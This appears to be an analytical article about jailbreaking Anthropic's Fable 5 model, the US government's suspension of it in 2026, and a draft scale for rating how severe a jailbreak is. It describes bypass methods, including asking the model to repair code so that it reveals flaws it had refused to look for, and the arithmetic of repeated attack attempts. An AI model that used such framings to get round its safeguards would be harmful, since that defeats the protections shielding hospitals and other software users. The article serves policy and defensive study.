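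A strangely worded request that confuses the model may well confuse the classifier too, so adding layers of safeguards helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In that case, two safeguards that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss only one in a hundred. Records and bans are useful partly because they can work after both the model and the classifier have failed.

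### The safety margin and its price

A classifier needs a cutoff between harmless and dangerous requests. If the lab sets it exactly where it thinks the danger begins, small misjudgements can let dangerous requests through. Anthropic therefore sets a stricter cutoff that also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

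After the model's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which it wants the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data to an attacker | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
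| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The safety margin covers mostly low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic separates the prohibited category from the high-risk one by whether attackers or defenders gain more. Ransomware is of very little use to defenders, whereas security firms write exploits every day with their clients' permission. A classifier has only the text of a request and can't verify that permission, so Anthropic blocks both categories for general users.

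Finding vulnerabilities appears in two categories, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Someone who submits a program for checking usually can't know whether it contains an easy flaw or one that only Fable could find, and the classifier may not be able to tell either. The boundary between the categories also moves, because in a few months several models may be able to find a flaw that only Fable can find today.

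When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, most versions of the product notify the user and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A user whose request is blocked by mistake therefore usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, which makes a wide safety margin easier to accept. Anthropic reported at the launch that the classifiers blocked requests in less than 5% of sessions on average across all users, but a security analyst is likely to be blocked much more often than someone drafting letters. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so a defender without special access gains almost nothing from using Fable 5 for that work.

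The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks Fable is worth having even if its safeguards flag some harmless requests, because the realistic alternative to a cautious Fable was no Fable at all, which would have left everybody with Opus all of the time. This is a good answer to most users' complaints, but it is less convincing for biologists, since at launch Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus too. When the model came back, it had a classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique from Amazon's report. That classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign uses.

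### Why testers keep getting through

A lab could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks by having it refuse every request. Once the model answers some requests, its safeguards have to distinguish those from forbidden ones, and people can phrase both kinds in endless ways. The lab trains its classifiers on examples, including attacks that its own systems generate, but an attacker can keep trying requests unlike any of them and needs only one to succeed. This doesn't prove that perfect resistance is impossible, and Anthropic claims only that it "probably" is. Attempts to break the safeguards provide stronger evidence.

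In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that four unnamed public models were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", according to Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*. Some produced harmful answers without a jailbreak. By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

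Jailbreaking had come to require much more effort, however. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This progress doesn't extend to every model or every subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, put the effort to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, attributes the gains to the labs' investment in engineering. More capable models aren't automatically safer. In AISI's data, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI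 also suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend. Cybersecurity has many, so safeguards as strict as those for biology would also turn away people who repair software.

Results from 2026 show how hard it is to prevent the misuse of models for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model used tools over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify that the final version worked because OpenAI had given it a wrongly configured one.

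Fable 5 resisted for longer, at least on long tasks. AISI's testers needed a few hours to get single answers, then spent about two more days on tasks with several steps. They sometimes got the model to carry out multiple malicious steps but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable with other models, because its testers had to adapt their methods and had little time.

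Other attackers were less successful. Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan offered rewards for jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 running with safeguards much like Fable's. By 5 June they had received about 100,000 attempts, from roughly 1,000 hours of work. Two succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task, and neither was universal. Anthropic says to treat these results with caution because participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and because the safeguards weren't identical to Fable's.

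Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, had more time and better tools. After spending five days adapting a jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards, it got the similarly protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It then spent about five days applying an automated technique that AISI had announced in February as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It found no universal jailbreak, but it did get answers to some individual requests.

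All of these tests took place before the launch, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. An independent comparison followed on 29 July. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak this way. The cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for a jailbreak of Grok that covered only cybersecurity. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

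These prices are for an attacker who relies on FAR.AI's tools and puts in little effort. A skilled person who studies what works could find many more jailbreaks, and FAR.AI calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". But the difference between $24 and $14,000 is too large to be just a quirk of the method, and it shows that labs whose models are easy to break could do much better with existing defences.

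### What it means to block 99% of attempts

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that the safeguard blocks two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

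Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has just under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance. A better safeguard would make the attacker work longer, but success would still be possible.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If a classifier reliably recognises a certain request, an attacker gains nothing by sending it 100 times. But an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

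The chance of success per attempt also varies widely. Raconteur reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in AISI's evaluations produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4 for every 100 attempts. In Anthropic's public contest, only two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded. Yet AISI's experts got single answers from Fable 5 within hours, so an average over thousands of contestants is a poor guide to what a skilled team can do. Anthropic claims that its July classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases", but that figure covers one known technique and can't be used to calculate how often an unknown one would work.

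Bans make repeated attempts harder. If the lab closes an account after 10 blocked attempts, the chance of success per account drops to about 10%. An attacker with 10 accounts can get back to 63%, but has to open them without the lab noticing that they are connected, and every attempt leaves a record the lab can study.

Even a successful attempt may not help an attacker much. AISI points out that the model's answer to a harmful request may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. An attack on a company also usually takes many steps. If it requires five answers and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting one, the attacker will need about 500 attempts on average, compared with 100 for a single answer, and the lab will have many more chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the same technique works for all five answers, so a lab can reasonably treat one universal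 jailbreak as more urgent than dozens of narrow ones.

### Whether a lab should release a model it can't fully secure

If Anthropic expects people to break Fable's safeguards, one may ask why it sells the model. Anthropic earns the revenue, but the damage from an attack falls on others, such as a hospital or water company. In most industries, a manufacturer would have to justify selling a product if it knew that the safety device would fail under deliberate attack and that criminals had good reason to attack it. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. When it withheld Mythos Preview, it made a general release of such capabilities conditional on stronger safeguards, and it released Fable 5 only after it judged that it had them.

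A rule that required perfect resistance would have kept every model AISI tested through 2025 off the market, including models far too weak to do serious harm. It would also have deprived defenders of tools they use to find and fix flaws. A more workable rule would be based on how much an attacker would gain from a jailbreak, how much time and money finding one would take, and whether the lab would notice and fix the weakness before many people had used it. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

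Delaying misuse is useful because capabilities spread anyway. AISI notes that building a model with a given skill becomes cheaper over time, so eventually somebody will offer that skill without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models create what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability but criminals can't yet use it easily. This leaves time for repairs and new rules.

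This defence of releasing an imperfectly protected model depends on what attackers can get from other models. FAR.AI expects that an attacker who is refused by one model will try others until one complies. If Grok 4.5 would help with an attack for $24, keeping Fable off the market does little to prevent it. If only Fable could help, it doesn't matter that other models are easier to break, and the attacker has good reason to spend far more than $14,000. Several days of resistance may also be too short when the model can find a serious flaw in software that runs on millions of machines, because the attacker needs the answer only once and a fix can take weeks to reach every machine.

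The lab also has to be able to respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic says it is building a team to monitor its jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, and it invites researchers to submit what they find. It can act on those reports because Fable runs on computers where Anthropic can replace a classifier or close an account. A lab can't do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off additional monitors. A lab that publishes a model's weights therefore has to judge the release by what the model can do without safeguards.

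## The Fable 5 suspension: from a reported jailbreak to an export control

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline that Friday night. In between, researchers at Amazon got past part of its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about it. The jailbreak was simple, and published descriptions largely agree on how it worked. The case for the government's decision depends largely on whether the jailbreak gave anyone access to a dangerous capability, which is disputed.

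### The launch and the Amazon report

Anthropic told officials Fable's launch date several times and they didn't object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing unit also evaluated Fable before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic claims the government explicitly approved the release. Administration officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. An official who doesn't object to a launch date hasn't necessarily approved the product, so the two sides may have left the same meetings with different ideas of what they had agreed.

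The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. According to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, but a source close to Anthropic says the company cut off access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

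Amazon researchers tested Fable's safeguards within days of its launch and wrote up what they found, although Amazon had reasons to keep quiet about a flaw. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and sells its models through its cloud division, AWS. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to. With some further manual work, the researchers turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

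A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same process to find vulnerabilities.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about Fable that day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of other labs.

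It isn't clear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

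### Friday 12 June

Officials first tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. One told Axios they spent hours on this early on Friday. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1pm call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without explaining what it was.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to the Politico report that Nolan cites, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue. These accounts can be reconciled, because officials could reasonably have taken it as a refusal if Amodei told them that the finding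 was minor and that other models could do the same. But Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon its real choice was whether to withdraw the models.

The deadline passed at 2:30pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, then called Amodei to tell him that a letter was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21pm and used existing export rules to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*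 (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10pm. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), citing an unnamed US official, reports that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the account is right, the government wanted to cut off American users too and used a rule about foreigners to do it.

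### From the shutdown to the return

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. On Monday 15 June they met officials in talks led by the Commerce Department and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Anthropic's team included its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials also wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the launch and its communication with the White House better. The talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place.

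The technical dispute took longer. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The heads of the agencies then gave their approval one by one. Another source said far more agencies had taken part than anyone would expect for a single technical problem.

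Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the original order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the recipients as major US firms and government agencies. Fable stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted the listed organisations more than it trusted Fable's classifiers.

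Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its foreign partners, but it was still coordinating with the government on when they would get it.

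### The argument for suspending the model

Officials explained themselves in pieces, through Lutnick's letter, Sacks's post and anonymous remarks to reporters. Together their reasons amount to an argument with five premises:

1. The model underneath Fable is dangerous.
2. Only safeguards keep that danger from the public.
3. Amazon showed a way past the safeguards within days of the launch.
4. The bypass reaches the dangerous capability, or shows that other bypasses could.
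5. Waiting for a fix costs more than suspending the model.

If all five are true, the government had good reason to suspend Fable until Anthropic had fixed the safeguards.

Anthropic itself said the underlying model was dangerous when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. In its account of the suspension, it also claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. About 100 security professionals who signed an open letter against the controls called Mythos-class models "quite good" at these tasks but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The British tests partly support them, since GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview. A model can be dangerous even if others match it, so the existence of rivals matters more for judging how much harm a suspension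 would prevent.

There is also little dispute that the public's protection depends on safeguards. In its launch notice, AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers". Anthropic says Fable offers attackers nothing unique because its safeguards are so strong. This also means that their failure would matter more than the failure of similar safeguards on a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't consider other models on the market a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. This explains why officials could treat a jailbreak of Fable as urgent when they had ignored jailbreaks of many other models.

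Moussouris disputes that Amazon found a bypass. She argues that repairing code and testing the repair is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and that Fable was right to help. This is a good argument for allowing the request. But the researchers did get past a safeguard, even if what they obtained was harmless, because Fable had refused to look for security flaws in the code and then revealed some when they asked differently. Anthropic calls the case borderline and classes it as a minor jailbreak.

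One administration official faulted Anthropic for releasing Fable despite knowing it could be jailbroken. Anthropic had said publicly that this could happen, and AISI's testers had bypassed some of the safeguards before the launch, so officials learned little from the Amazon report about whether a jailbreak was possible. The report could justify a suspension only if it showed that a bypass gave access to something dangerous.

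### What the bypass proved

AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, written by its security chief, Amy Herzog, and dated 30 June, is the best statement of Amazon's concern. Herzog writes that Amazon, Anthropic and their partners agree that these safeguards exist above all to stop adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", so that defenders can protect their systems before attackers get the same help. She doesn't discuss Jassy's calls or the details of the jailbreak, but her view implies that a safeguard fails at its main task if it blocks a search for flaws while allowing a repair that reveals them. An attacker could take the code of a widely used program, ask for repairs and study the changes to find the flaws.

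The government had Amazon's report, and a US official told Axios that it also ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. Officials maintained in calls with Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They may have seen something that neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has described.

Anthropic responded by testing other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and several older versions of Claude. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had involved only routine defensive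 work.

The comparison is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were of little use to an attacker, who could have got them elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained. The results on Amazon's code would look the same whether the bypass gave a user Mythos's full ability to find flaws or worked only for easy flaws, with the classifiers stopping anything harder. In both cases, Fable would find the easy flaws, and so would Opus and Kimi. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't.

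Pre-launch tests suggest that the bypass wouldn't have led to a complete attack, since the classifiers flagged nearly all of Fable's exploit-writing and AISI's testers couldn't reliably get the model to finish long malicious tasks. But the published tests give less reassurance about an attacker who needs only one answer from Fable, such as the location of an unknown flaw in a popular program, and could then write the exploit with another model or by hand.

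The demonstration code is also harder to dismiss than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the identification of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it first mentioned the exploit code 18 days later. It classes writing exploits as a high-risk activity that Fable should block. However, a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw to check that the repaired program resists it. Fable may have written only a test of this kind, though an attacker could still build on the same few lines. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether the code made a program crash or took control of the machine, which would be much more serious.

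The open letter supports Anthropic's comparison by listing several models that can review code in much the same way. Its signatories know the field well and include people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe. But Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, writes that her colleagues hadn't read it, so they were judging the technique from descriptions. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals do with AI every day, but it can't show what Amazon or the government found.

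The public evidence that the bypass had reached a dangerous capability looks weak, but on 12 June it was reasonable to think that it might lead to one. Officials had just learned that Fable would reveal flaws if a user asked for a repair, and nobody had shown them the limits of this behavior. How much weight such a possibility deserves depends on how much harm could result from waiting to find out.

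### Whether the government could have waited

One way to compare the costs is to let *p* be the chance that, before Anthropic fixes the safeguard, somebody uses the bypass for an attack they couldn't have carried out with other tools. Let *L* be the damage from that attack and *C* the cost of the suspension. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the attack would cause $10 billion in damage and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected damage is $100 million, so a suspension is worth it if it costs less than that. If attackers can get the same help from Haiku 4.5, *p* is close to zero and even a cheap suspension is a mistake. Nobody has published estimates of these quantities, but the formula shows why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is also relevant to the cost of waiting.

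Officials had several reasons to think that waiting was dangerous. A government can restore access to a model after two weeks, but an attacker who has learned of a flaw in a bank's software will still know about it. Customers had had Fable for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8, since the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models. Officials also had warnings from a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success and from at least five others. They had to weigh these against the assurance of Anthropic, which sold the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and White House officials called the controls a last resort.

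Officials may also have believed that someone was already exploiting the models. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would make delay much riskier. But the source didn't explain how the group had gained access or how the White House had learned of it, and an Anthropic spokesperson said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

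Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to every lab would stop nearly all new frontier models, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. The administration replied that it was concerned only with models at the level of Mythos or above. That answers the objection for June, but less well as other labs reach that level, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arguably had by September. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. If they did, they later dropped the demand, because Fable came back with safeguards that Anthropic openly described as imperfect.

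In principle, Anthropic could have searched its stored traffic for other people using Amazon's technique, which would have helped officials judge how urgent the problem was. Its 30 June account doesn't report results from such a search.

The suspension also hurt defenders. Companies using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks, and partners outside the United States lost it for longer. They could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable when it was suspended, and politicians in France took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed its own AI systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less open with the government about their models. Companies that find jailbreaks may also become less willing to report them, since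 Amazon's warning led within a day to the loss of a product it sold.

The five-premise argument also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Only a small group of partners had this model, and they already had permission to use it for security work, so they didn't need a jailbreak. Lutnick's stated fear that the models could reach foreign military intelligence applies more directly to Mythos 5, as does the earlier dispute over the Korean company. Both suggest a second case for restriction, based on who Anthropic's partners were, which might have justified an order on Mythos 5 even if Amazon had never tested Fable.

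Some critics suspected an ulterior motive. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether national security was really driving the decision, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied that the company's dispute with the Pentagon had played any part. The hostility was real, but it doesn't show that the security concern was false. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had earlier helped repair relations with the company.

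A narrower measure might have addressed the concern about the jailbreak. Fable already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have extended this to most code repair requests over the weekend while it worked on a better safeguard. Programmers would have gotten worse answers for a few days, but everyone else could have kept using Fable. Anthropic's insistence that there was nothing to fix and the 90-minute deadline both made such a compromise harder.

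### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic reports that the classifier it trained in response to Amazon's report blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says the model may give some information in the remaining cases, but in too little detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic had argued that the jailbreak was harmless partly because Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. Since blocked requests go to Opus, an attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment might still learn about those flaws. The classifier would help mainly against someone who used the technique on harder code, where Fable might find flaws that Opus would miss. It makes most sense as a response to the worry that the bypass could reveal more than Amazon had found, though Anthropic never accepted that it did.

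Herzog wrote that Amazon's testers had helped improve the protections, and that Fable now offered much stronger reasoning in most fields without giving adversaries significant new capabilities. As a seller of Fable, Amazon had an interest in saying so, but it had also shown in June that it was willing to warn of a problem.

Ordinary programmers face more false alarms as a result. Anthropic says it will try to reduce these, but its announcement gives no figure for them. Moussouris had predicted something like this in June, when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence. The 99% figure suggests that Anthropic did block the behaviour, but made the model somewhat worse for defence. After Fable's return, Luta Security went further and argued that models restricted in this way are more dangerous than models with no guardrails, since attackers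 can turn to foreign and open-weight models that US export controls don't reach.

### What remains unpublished

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter of 12 June four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review. The evidence behind the letter, including Amazon's report and the government's own tests, is not public. Neither are the reasons CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to confirm which legal powers it had used and whether it had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

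Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's opinion of the safeguards. It writes that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new versions and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. Anthropic's account doesn't necessarily contradict the official who said that CAISI had asked for further fixes, because safeguards can be strong in general and still have a gap that needs closing. But Anthropic chose which part of the testers' opinion to pass on, and outsiders can't tell what the testers criticised without seeing the assessment.

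Secrecy made sense in June because a detailed account of the jailbreak would have helped people use it. That reason became weaker once Anthropic had blocked the technique, though variations might still work. Even a short summary of the report could resolve much of the dispute. Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers gave their code to Mythos and Opus as well as to Fable, so the report may already contain some of the missing evidence on whether Fable, once past its safeguards, found any flaw that Mythos could find and Opus couldn't.

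## Measuring how severe a jailbreak is

Anthropic called the jailbreak that Amazon reported minor, while officials treated it as a threat to national security. The two sides disagreed about the facts and also had no common terms for how serious a jailbreak is. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complained to Axios about the communication, and that one felt the two sides spoke different languages. Gold (2026), in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, quotes a related complaint from Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She accepted that national security requires discretion, but found "the absence of any meaningful process" striking.

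### What each side was building

Security teams share a standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic pointed out on 30 June that the AI industry had no equivalent for jailbreaks, so developers couldn't agree on which to fix first and governments had no standard for when to act. Anthropic was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose report had led to the suspension was helping to decide how to grade such reports. Anthropic published an early draft at the start of July.

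In an order of 2 June, the White House asked labs to share their most advanced models for cybersecurity vetting before release and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Vetting can show officials what a model can do, but they still need a way to judge jailbreaks reported after launch. Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It also said the government had given feedback on its draft.

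### The four axes of the draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic calls the lowest level informational and the highest critical, with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To find a jailbreak's level, an assessor first scores it on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores lowest | What scores highest |
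|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Nothing beyond existing tools (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
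| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential (0) | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The first and third axes involve different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help someone who already knows how to break into computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that only a prompting specialist can reproduce may still help an expert hacker a great deal.

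The quality of the answers also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model tells an attacker that a program has 100 flaws, but only three are real. Picking out those three takes the expertise the model was supposed to replace, so the capability gain score goes down.

The assessor then adds the scores. If *g* is capability gain, *b* breadth, *w* ease of weaponization and *d* discoverability, the total is

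*S* = *g* + *b* + *w* + *d*, provided that *g* is greater than 0.

If *g* is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total determines the initial level, with the highest totals in the critical band. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials, where an attacker types database commands into a web form, as CJS-0.

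Assessors may raise the initial level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The model may have produced something dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The lab may be unable to fix the weakness soon. Or the jailbreak may become much more dangerous when combined with others the lab hasn't fixed.

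### How the date changes the score

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021, and companies around the world rushed to repair their systems.

Anthropic gives three examples of a jailbroken model finding this flaw at different times. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of servers through a flaw nobody else knew about, so the capability gain is high. If the technique worked only on this flaw, its breadth would be 0, which would keep the total down. But Anthropic lists an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as an example of a reason to raise the level.

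In the third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in each example, but the attacker's other options had improved.

The days just after the disclosure are harder to score. A jailbroken model that found the flaw would no longer have helped attackers, who could read about it in the news. One that wrote a reliable attack before others had one could still have helped, so an assessor has to judge what each answer adds at each stage of an attack. The danger from Log4Shell also fell more slowly than the score would have, because many servers remained unpatched. CJS-0 means only that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they don't already have, and the flaw may still be doing damage.

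### Two scores for the Amazon bypass

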